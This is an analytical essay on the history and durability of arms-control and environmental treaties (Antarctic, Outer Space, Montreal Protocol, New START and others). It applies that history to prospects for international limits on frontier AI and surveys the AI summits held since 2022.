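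### Four treaties that cost little

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. Twelve countries ran research stations there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and they wanted to continue their research without arguing over who owned the territory. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to negotiate, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.

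The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and the main parties may inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections while resisting them at home, probably because its polar stations had few secrets. No country had to renounce its territorial claim, since the treaty only freezes the dispute over claims. Nobody had found a military use for the continent that was worth the expense, or minerals that anyone could profitably mine.

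The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans military bases on the Moon and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Each superpower feared having the other's bombs overhead. Neither knew who would reach the Moon first, so both had a reason to bar the winner from claiming it. They gave up little because missiles launched from the ground could deliver a warhead more cheaply and accurately than a satellite. The treaty permits those missiles, as well as spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit.

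The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. His administration considered germs unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and it worried that such a cheap weapon would mostly help poorer states. The convention has no inspectors, so a government that meant to cheat could sign and give up little. The Soviet Union signed and secretly expanded its programme.

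In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, in a protocol to a treaty on conventional weapons. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. The United States and China had developed portable lasers that could damage eyes, but no army had used such weapons on a large scale. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind people by accident.

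The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, acknowledges that the Antarctic and space treaties came before any major disaster. It expects agreement on AI to be harder to reach because of competition at home, political polarisation and the growing tendency to treat AI as a national security issue.

### Whether earlier wars count as the crisis

Someone who believes a crisis is necessary could reply that these treaties followed older crises. Chesterman traces the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which grew out of the same revulsion at chemical weapons, also banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Outer Space Treaty built on a United Nations resolution of October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Option Space suggests that the same crisis helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

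These influences are real, but if a war fifty years earlier counts as a crisis, every modern treaty followed one and no evidence could contradict the claim. Leicht comes close to this problem with the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He accepts that the deal was preventive but classes it as reactive because the destructive power of nuclear weapons had long been clear, a standard that would make almost any arms control agreement reactive.

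Cold War fear doesn't explain the treaties any better. It was present in all the years when negotiations failed, so it can't explain why governments agreed on space in 1967 and not in 1957. None of the four treaties came from an event that forced leaders to decide quickly.

### The road to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics. They are cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made CFCs dangerous. The chemicals would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that absorbs much of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

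Many people took the warning about CFCs seriously before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) describes how Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC sprays, and how the United States, Canada and several other countries later restricted them. In 1977 the US Congress authorised regulation of any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, so regulators did not have to wait for proof.

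In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted limits, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union did not. The two sides agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol within two years. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. Governments had set the timetable for what became the Montreal Protocol before the public knew of the ozone hole.

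In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, recalled that European governments relied so heavily on their chemical companies that one official instruction was on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. American companies were more flexible. An alliance of about 500 producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the formal talks began. They had reason to want other countries bound too, because American courts might otherwise have forced the government to regulate American firms alone.

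In 1987, members of President Reagan's cabinet tried to weaken the American position on CFCs. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that an analysis by the White House's own economists helped defeat them. The economists estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. Reagan approved the stronger position in June. With returns that high, the United States could lose much of the benefit to cheating by other countries and still gain more than it spent.

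In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

### How far the ozone hole influenced the talks

Benedick writes that the Antarctic ozone hole had little influence on the Montreal Protocol negotiations. It was alarming, but most scientists considered it an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The negotiators relied on forecasts of slow worldwide ozone depletion, which no measurement had yet confirmed. Benedick describes the treaty as "not a response to harmful developments or events, but rather preventive action". Scientists did not prove that CFCs had caused the hole until March 1988, six months after the signing.

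Benedick was describing his own achievement and wanted to convince senators that governments can act before the science is certain. But the main counter-argument partly supports his account. In *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) accept that negotiators officially excluded the ozone hole from the talks, and quote the policy scholar Edward Parson, who found all the records consistent on this point. But they argue that pictures of the hole influenced the talks anyway.

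Bright colours on NASA's satellite maps made a thinning of the ozone look like a gap in the sky. The *New York Times* printed one of the maps in November 1985, and television programmes later showed animated versions. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessment, showed the maps to delegates. One delegate compared the effect to a jury hearing evidence that the judge then strikes from the record. Watson later said the hole had particularly impressed the Europeans, the main opponents of controls.

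Other accounts treat the ozone hole as decisive. Andersen and colleagues present the Montreal Protocol as a response to it, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says governments were "spurred on" by its discovery. *The Option Space* calls the hole a warning shot that ended ten years of successful industry lobbying, but only because institutions and solutions were ready.

The ozone hole can't explain why governments had already scheduled the talks, or the White House analysis, which counted skin cancer deaths in the United States and so depended on ozone over that country, not over Antarctica. The hole may well have made the Europeans give way sooner, but Grevsmühl and Briday concede that nobody can measure the pressure it created and that press coverage was fairly light. Even if the hole was decisive, it was a warning rather than a disaster. Scientists found it with instruments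 before it had done people any obvious harm, and governments took another 28 months to sign.

Governments accepted a moderate limit in 1987 on the basis of a theory, but a sudden shock better explains why they tightened it afterward. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, had refused that month to stop making CFCs. Within weeks the company announced that it would stop. In June 1990, 53 countries meeting in London agreed to ban the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, as the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported. The list of controlled substances eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

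### Substitutes, trade and money

The Option Space attributes much of the treaty's success to DuPont, which it says had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, but the dates fit this poorly. Companies did have other propellants for spray cans because of the earlier American restrictions. For many other uses, Benedick says, the treaty's targets were beyond the best technology of the time, and the race for substitutes began after the signing. Four months later, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. Companies invested because they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. Falkner (2005) considers business interests that favour regulation a key ingredient of effective environmental agreements, and in this case the treaty helped create some of those interests.

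The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later many products that contained CFCs. A simple model shows why this can make an agreement grow. Suppose a country saves *g* by staying outside, but would lose trade worth *T* if every other country joined. If the members make up a share *s* of the market, the country loses *sT*, so joining pays once

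***s* > *g*/*T*.**

If *g* is a quarter of *T*, the country should join when members account for more than 25% of the market, and each new member increases what the rest lose by staying out. Hatz describes a similar proposal for AI called "Chips for Peace", in which member states would share the benefits of AI and deny non-members essential inputs such as chips.

Poorer countries needed a different incentive. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem", and neither India nor China signed in 1987. The 1990 London meeting created a fund to help developing countries comply, with up to $240 million for its first three years. India and China then joined the treaty. The fund has since provided $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

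The ozone layer is recovering. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors it, attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the layer to recover later this century.

### When a race becomes too expensive

The Washington Naval Treaty required more military sacrifice than any of the four treaties that required little sacrifice. Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships that they could barely afford or no longer wanted to pay for. Britain owed the United States huge war debts, Congress was reluctant to fund more ships, and Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 large warships, some of them unfinished. The three powers agreed to limit their battleship fleets in the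 ratio 5:5:3, with smaller fleets for France and Italy.

No sudden shock caused this. As Leicht points out, the race had already continued for years after the First World War despite its cost.

The two-state game shows why expense can succeed where fear fails. Let *r* be what a state pays to race, beyond any costs already in the original scores, and subtract it from the payoff of whichever state races. The average payoffs become:

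Restrain: 3*q* − *c* + *cq*

Race: 3*q* + 1 − *c* − *r*

A state now does better to stop when *q* > (1 − *r*)/*c*. With the shared danger *c* at 2, it needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival will stop when *r* is 0, but only more than 25% sure when *r* is 0.5. Once *r* passes 1, a state prefers to stop whatever its rival does, which raising *c* alone could never achieve.

As Leicht suggests, an AI race could end the same way. But taxpayers paid for battleships, while most frontier AI is funded by private investors who hope to profit from it. Their spending does not strain government budgets as battleships did, so *r* may stay low for governments even as companies spend enormous sums.

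### Selection bias

Chatham House and Chesterman drew most of their examples from crises, and The Option Space uses warning shots that people often mention in discussions of AI. These cases can help explain why some crises lead to agreements and others do not, but they can't show that agreements need a crisis. That conclusion would reflect selection bias, because a search that starts from crises will never find an agreement reached without one.

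A fair test needs cases with and without a crisis, and both groups must include successful and failed attempts at agreement. It must also define "crisis" before counting cases. Otherwise, one can always find a suitable event in the years before a success and overlook similar events before a failure. The table counts an agreement as following a crisis if governments concluded it within three years of the end of a related crisis. It includes only legally binding agreements, so it excludes the unfinished pandemic treaty.

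| | Binding agreement | No binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis** | Cuban missile crisis; Chernobyl; SARS (revised health regulations, 2005); COVID-19 (amended health regulations, 2024) | Hiroshima; U-2 incident; Three Mile Island; 2008 financial crisis; Fukushima; Ebola, 2014; WannaCry |
| **No crisis** | Washington Naval Treaty; IAEA statute; Antarctic Treaty; Outer Space Treaty; Non-Proliferation Treaty; Biological Weapons Convention; 1987 missile treaty; Montreal Protocol (disputed); blinding laser ban | Limits on aircraft between the world wars; autonomous weapons; frontier AI so far; many others that nobody recorded |

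The lower left cell lists nine agreements reached without a crisis, or eight if Montreal is excluded, so a crisis is not necessary. Governments have also given up valuable things without one, as when the naval powers scrapped ships and the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty.

The result depends partly on the three-year limit. A longer limit would include more real influences but also more false ones. With a five-year limit, the naval treaty would count as following the First World War and the space treaty as following the Cuban missile crisis. But the 1963 test ban would be attributed to the U-2 incident, which had wrecked an earlier attempt at a ban.

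A crisis could still make agreement more likely without being necessary. Four of the eleven crises in the table (36%) led to binding agreements. The rate without a crisis is unknown, because hardly anyone records the agreements that governments never seriously attempted. If there were 100 such cases alongside the nine successes, the rate would be about 8%, and agreement would be more than four times as likely after a crisis. If there were only ten, the rate would be 47%, and crises would seem to make agreement less likely. The 36% is also unreliable, because the table contains well-known cases rather than a random sample.

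The list of agreements reached without a crisis has its own bias, because people remember the treaties that succeeded. These treaties show that preventive agreements are possible, but not that they are likely. Hatz reports related cautions from researchers who study the early nuclear age, who have only one such history to learn from and can't rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise.

### How closely AI resembles these technologies

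The argument's fourth premise is that AI is similar enough to other fields for their history to be a guide. The comparison below is approximate and describes each technology as governments saw it when they negotiated.

| Technology | Military value | Main actors | Detecting violations | Substitutes | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic bases | Low | 12 governments | Easy | Bases elsewhere | Slow |
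| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Two superpowers | Hard before launch | Ground-launched missiles | Fast |
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | A few governments | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | Moderate |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Several armies | Hard | Other weapons | Moderate |
| CFCs | Low | A few dozen governments and a few large producers | Fairly easy | Some in 1987, most later | Slow |
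| Battleships | High | Five navies | Easy | Smaller ships, submarines, aircraft | Years per ship |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | A few governments | Tests and large sites are visible; hidden work is harder to find | None | Fast at first |
| Frontier AI | High and rising | Two leading states and a few companies | Large sites are visible; software is hard to inspect | Weaker or narrower AI for some uses | Very fast |

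Frontier AI is least like the technologies that states gave up easily. It has much higher military value and many civilian uses. A state could give up blinding lasers without affecting its hospitals, banks or factories, but strict limits on AI might affect all three.

Narrow military rules on AI more closely resemble the agreements reached without a disaster. Chesterman notes that a red line against using AI in nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support. Governments have little desire to let a machine launch their missiles, so they would give up about as little under such a rule as they did under the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The rule also would not restrict the development of frontier models.

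The large role of private companies in AI is less of an obstacle to an agreement than one would expect from comparisons with the nuclear age. A few large companies also made most CFCs, and they accepted a treaty once they expected regulation and could sell substitutes. An AI company that had to stop developing stronger models could keep selling its current ones, but it would lose the prospect of the much larger profits that attract its investors.

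Inspection is harder to compare between nuclear and AI agreements. Hatz's review describes work by Mauricio Baker, who argues that verifying an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips. The review also covers Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. They add that developers can release a trained model's weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

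Negotiators also have less time with AI. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, whereas ChatGPT is only four years old. Hatz suggests that AI may change faster than researchers can work out which historical comparison fits it best.

According to several works in the review, governments lack the consensus on the dangers of AI that they had on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. A crisis could create that consensus, as measurements in 1988 did for ozone, but it would not make software easier to inspect or give governments a harmless substitute for the most powerful models.

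## Whether agreements made after a crisis last

An AI agreement that governments make out of fear after a crisis achieves little if they abandon it once the fear fades. Most of the agreements that followed the crises described earlier are still in force, but few required much of their parties. Several arms control agreements that required more have collapsed, often because one party came to want what the agreement restricted.

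### Four measures of durability

Legal survival is the easiest measure to check, because a treaty is either in force or not. Membership is whether the states that matter have joined and stayed, and compliance is whether they follow the treaty's terms. Continuing effect is whether the agreement still changes how states behave. Judging this takes some guesswork, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

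An agreement can do well on one measure and badly on another. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. France and China never joined the 1963 test ban, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, so the ban may have influenced countries it did not bind. The table draws partly on the review of past treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The last column is the most debatable.

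| Agreement | Legal survival | Membership | Compliance | Continuing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | In force | France and China never joined | Good | Strong, even on non-members |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | In force | North Korea left; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Mostly good | Probably strong |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | In force | 189 parties; no exits | Secret Soviet programme | Disputed |
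| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | In force | Nearly every state; no exits | Good | Strong |
| New START, 2010 | Expired in 2026 | Both parties until the end, though Russia suspended participation | Doubtful after 2023 | Russia said it would keep to the limits for now |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | In force | The United States left twice | Only 57 of 194 parties had filed new plans seven months after the deadline | Unclear |
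| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Ended | The United States left in 2018 | Good until 2019 | Little or none |

### How five arms agreements ended

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the race to build battleships for more than a decade, although navies went on competing in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone then or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its navy had long resented being allowed fewer battleships than Britain or America, and by then Japan had seized Manchuria and was leaving the League of Nations.

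A crisis can also help to end an existing agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to start a nuclear war and survive the reply. It had no end date, but a party could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, saying that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. He had campaigned on missile defence the year before, so the attacks probably made leaving easier rather than causing it.

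The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile of the banned type, which Russia denied. The United States also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. It withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

Iran's 2015 deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Leicht notes that Iran mostly complied and that China and Russia supported the deal, "but even the JCPOA did not last". The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and President Obama never submitted it to the Senate. President Trump could therefore leave without asking Congress, and did so in May 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.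 Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the limits. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a US government finding that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024.

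The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied before the expiry, and that Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". According to the Associated Press, the expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without legal caps for the first time in more than half a century. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

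Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations on a successor to New START in December, and that the five main nuclear powers had made a stronger statement in 2022.

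Japan legally withdrew from the naval treaties, as the United States did from the ABM and INF treaties, and New START expired. Countries outside the agreements helped undermine several of them. The Bush administration pointed to smaller states with missiles when it left the ABM treaty, and the Trump administration pointed to China when it left the INF treaty. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face similar pressure from any third country that started to catch up.

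### Why the survivors are a poor comparison

By the three-year test used earlier, none of these five agreements followed a related crisis. The 1963 test ban, the Chernobyl conventions and the health regulations revised after SARS did, and all are still in force. On this crude comparison, agreements made after crises look more durable than others.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the two groups required very different things. A duty to report nuclear accidents gives a government little reason to leave, whereas limits on missiles or battleships become harder to accept each time a rival builds something new. The five agreements were also chosen because they ended, so they are not a random sample.

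The rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis are a better test, because they were expensive for banks. Chatham House notes that the G20 and the Financial Stability Board remain central to financial coordination almost 20 years later. Some national rules, however, have been loosened. In 2010 the US Congress ordered closer supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. In a review, the Federal Reserve concluded that looser rules and a less assertive approach had weakened its supervision of the bank.

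### How often states leave treaties

Most treaties never lose a member. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member. Some of the exits were administrative, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined a newer version.

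These figures are less reassuring for an agreement between two rivals. Helfer left out bilateral treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, which end when either party leaves. He found that states denounce bilateral treaties much more often. The count also does not measure how often states stay in a treaty and ignore it.

The United States is the most important country for an AI agreement, and it leaves international agreements fairly often. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 when the country withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation.

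A state's exit from one treaty can also make other agreements harder to reach. Schmidt finds that the remaining members speed up reforms to keep the treaty working, but the damage to diplomatic relations slows the reform of other treaties. Russia abandoned START II, another nuclear treaty, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect. By the same logic, an unrelated dispute over trade or nuclear weapons could weaken an AI agreement that was itself working well.

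### How often international organisations die

International organisations fare worse than treaties. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, tracked 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2006. By 2016, 216 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Some had merged into other bodies or been replaced, so the cooperation did not always end with the organisation.

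Death rates were highest during the Great Depression and the Second World War, followed by the First World War and the end of the Cold War. So the kind of upheaval that leads governments to found organisations also destroys them. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old died, compared with 27% of all organisations. Over the whole period, security organisations were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones, such as those that set standards. Organisations with few members were also more likely to die, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be because useful organisations attract more members.

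An AI agency that the United States and China founded with a few allies after a crisis would have all three disadvantages, because it would be new, small and concerned with security. It might last longer as a technical body with many members, like the International Telecommunication Union, which has survived since 1865. But limiting frontier AI would still be a question of power, even if the agency were called technical.

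Losing a member is usually less serious for an organisation than for a bilateral treaty. Von Borzyskowski examined withdrawals across 532 organisations and found that they do not generally cause an organisation to end, though a founding member's exit can make it end sooner. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive, often because they reformed or the member came back. An AI agency might therefore survive an American withdrawal but have little influence on American companies.

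Neither Helfer's database nor Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's records whether a crisis led to the agreement or organisation. The closest thing to a test is Helfer's finding that 14% of treaties concluded in the five years after the Second World War had lost at least one member by 2004, four times the overall rate. But these treaties were also the oldest in the sample, and Helfer thinks that treaties may have a shelf life, after which states leave because the terms are out of date. To separate the effect of a crisis from that of age, researchers would have to compare agreements that are equally old, cover similar subjects and require similar sacrifices.

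### What urgency does to an agreement

The most obvious danger is fading attention. Chatham House expects the opportunity for reform to close as attention shifts, established interests recover or another crisis begins. A company that accepts strict limits on its AI models in the month after a disaster may lobby against them a year later, when voters are thinking about something else.

Negotiators in a hurry also leave difficult terms vague. The conventions drafted hastily after the Chernobyl accident let each state judge which accidents to report. Vague terms may help a treaty survive, since a government has little reason to withdraw from an agreement it can interpret as it likes. An agreement to restrain "dangerous" AI models without defining the term could stay in force for decades and have almost no effect.

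Terms that the strong impose on the weak have a different problem, because the weak may recover. Leicht argues that the Treaty of Versailles impoverished and offended Germany so badly that it contributed to the collapse of German democracy. Many historians put more weight on the Depression, but resentment of the treaty clearly damaged some of the institutions it created. In 1936 Germany stopped cooperating with the commissions that governed its main rivers. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni quotes the British foreign secretary of the time, who said Germany justified this by saying that the relevant articles of the treaty were "dictated to Germany and not freely negotiated".

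China might object to an AI agreement that froze an American lead, as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. It could still sign because a crisis left it no good alternative, then withdraw once its own laboratories caught up.

Some agreements made after great upheavals do last. The Rhine commission dates from the peace settlement of 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, and still operates. Germany left it and the other international river commissions in 1936, but after the Second World War the Western allies controlled the river and kept the commission going.

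Urgency can also help agreements last, because it lets governments create institutions that are hard to undo later. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes three ways institutions become entrenched: people adjust their plans to the rules, staff accumulate expertise, and other organisations build their own procedures around the institution. This takes time, so a new body remains vulnerable for years, but the process can't start until the body is founded.

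National laws can have a similar effect. In 1990 the US Congress wrote the phase-out of CFCs into the Clean Air Act, so a president could not have freed American companies to make them just by leaving the Montreal Protocol. No such law protected the Iran deal. If Congress passed limits on frontier AI during a crisis, a later president who wanted to abandon them would need Congress to repeal them.

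### Why fixed limits on AI go out of date

Most proposals to limit frontier AI cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that such a cap would not stop progress, because better algorithms and training data let developers get more from the same computing power. A treaty could therefore keep all its members, with full compliance, and still restrain AI development less each year.

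Suppose that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every *h* years. If the cap at signing is *C*, the largest legal training run after *t* years can do what would originally have taken

***C* × 2^(*t*/*h*)**.

If *h* is one year, after five years the cap allows the equivalent of 32 times as much computing power as it did at signing. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to 1/32 of its original level. A run that needed 100,000 chips at signing would by then need 3,125, few enough that satellites might miss the data centre.

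The halving time is an assumption, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect. The cap could also become too strict if researchers found reliable ways to make powerful systems safe. Governments therefore need a procedure for raising or lowering the cap.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of substances already on its list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds everyone without a new round of ratification. This works partly because no country's CFCs were vital to its security. The United States and China would each probably insist on a veto over changes to an AI cap. Tightening the cap would then need the consent of both, perhaps years after the crisis that had made them willing to agree.

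### When limits on AI should end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which appeared in July 2026, is mainly about what should have to happen before countries raise an agreed limit on training runs or end the agreement. It assumes that China and the members of NATO have made such an agreement and that none of them can physically stop another from breaking it, so the main penalty for cheating is a loss of reputation.

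Past treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. The paper reviews nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and finds none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the parties can end it. Their exit clauses mostly cover a single state that wants to leave early.

The paper judges possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy, which it considers the most important, means that the condition tracks whether AI development has really become safe. The second is respect for sovereignty, because states will not join an agreement they cannot leave if they change their minds about AI. The other two are whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The table gives the paper's ratings for accuracy and sovereignty, with the main weakness of each option.

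| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; limits last until all parties agree to end them | Medium | Low | They may continue after the danger has passed |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | Developers can prepare to race on the day it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | States disagree about which events justify leaving |
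| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | A safe record with limited models says little about stronger ones, and opponents of relaxation could stage incidents |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | It needs exceptional cooperation, and a state whose participation is required could block relaxation |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |

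Progress in safety is the most accurate basis for deciding when to lift a treaty's limits, but safety tests can mislead. In trials the paper describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Countries that took the first result as proof of safety would have lifted the limits too soon.

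The paper therefore recommends settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose what developers and governments must achieve before the limits rise. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. The proposal follows the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, except that the AI limits would apply from the start.

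A party could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The clause is meant to protect members if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to compete with them. The paper proposes dropping it if no such outsider exists.

Exit clauses are hard to design well, as Helfer explains. An easy exit persuades more states to join and may let them promise more. But it also tempts them to leave when the agreement becomes inconvenient, and gives the others less reason to invest in complying. Banning exit does not reliably keep states in, either. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and it returned the following year.

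The four-month clause has a further weakness: members have to worry about another member using it to leave, as well as about outsiders. Most arms control treaties let the departing state decide for itself whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. A country with large data centres already running ordinary AI services could give notice, prepare its code and data, and start a much larger training run on the first day it was legal. Its rivals would have the same four months to prepare, so the notice might start a race.

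The most important design choice may be whether the limits lapse or continue when the parties disagree. Under the recommended design, they lapse unless the parties agree to extend them, so a country that wants to race can end them by withholding its consent. Even if each renewal had an 80% chance of success, the chance of three in a row, which would carry the agreement only to its eleventh year, would be 0.8³, or about 51%. If the limits instead continued until the parties agreed to relax them, they would survive a period of bad relations like the one in which New START expired. Governments would be more reluctant to sign such an agreement, but they would be most likely to accept it during a crisis.

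## What governments have agreed on AI since 2022

Since 2022 governments have faced a series of AI shocks, from the release of ChatGPT to break-ins by AI agents. None was a disaster, so their responses show how far governments will go when they are worried but have not yet suffered serious harm. By early December 2026 they had produced several declarations, a human rights treaty, a United Nations scientific panel, and a promise by the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents. No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a company may build.

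### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made the speed of AI progress obvious to politicians who had never followed the field. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety.

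The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories promised to study the risks together but accepted no legal duties. They also supported a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing new models.

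The Bletchley Declaration shows that leaders can respond to a forecast before an accident, as they did with the ozone layer. But it required almost nothing of its signatories, which helps explain how rivals could sign it within a year.

The binding measures of that period were national or European. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the US government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. EU lawmakers were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and they added rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable models in the EU have had to assess and reduce systemic risks.

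The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries and to foreign companies that sell there, so it is probably the strongest international rule on frontier AI. The EU could pass it because its members already had a common parliament, regulators and courts, whereas the United States and China have no shared institutions of this kind.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. In a joint statement, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Governments could later have based a limit on these thresholds. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement. Several governments also agreed to link their new AI safety institutes in a network.

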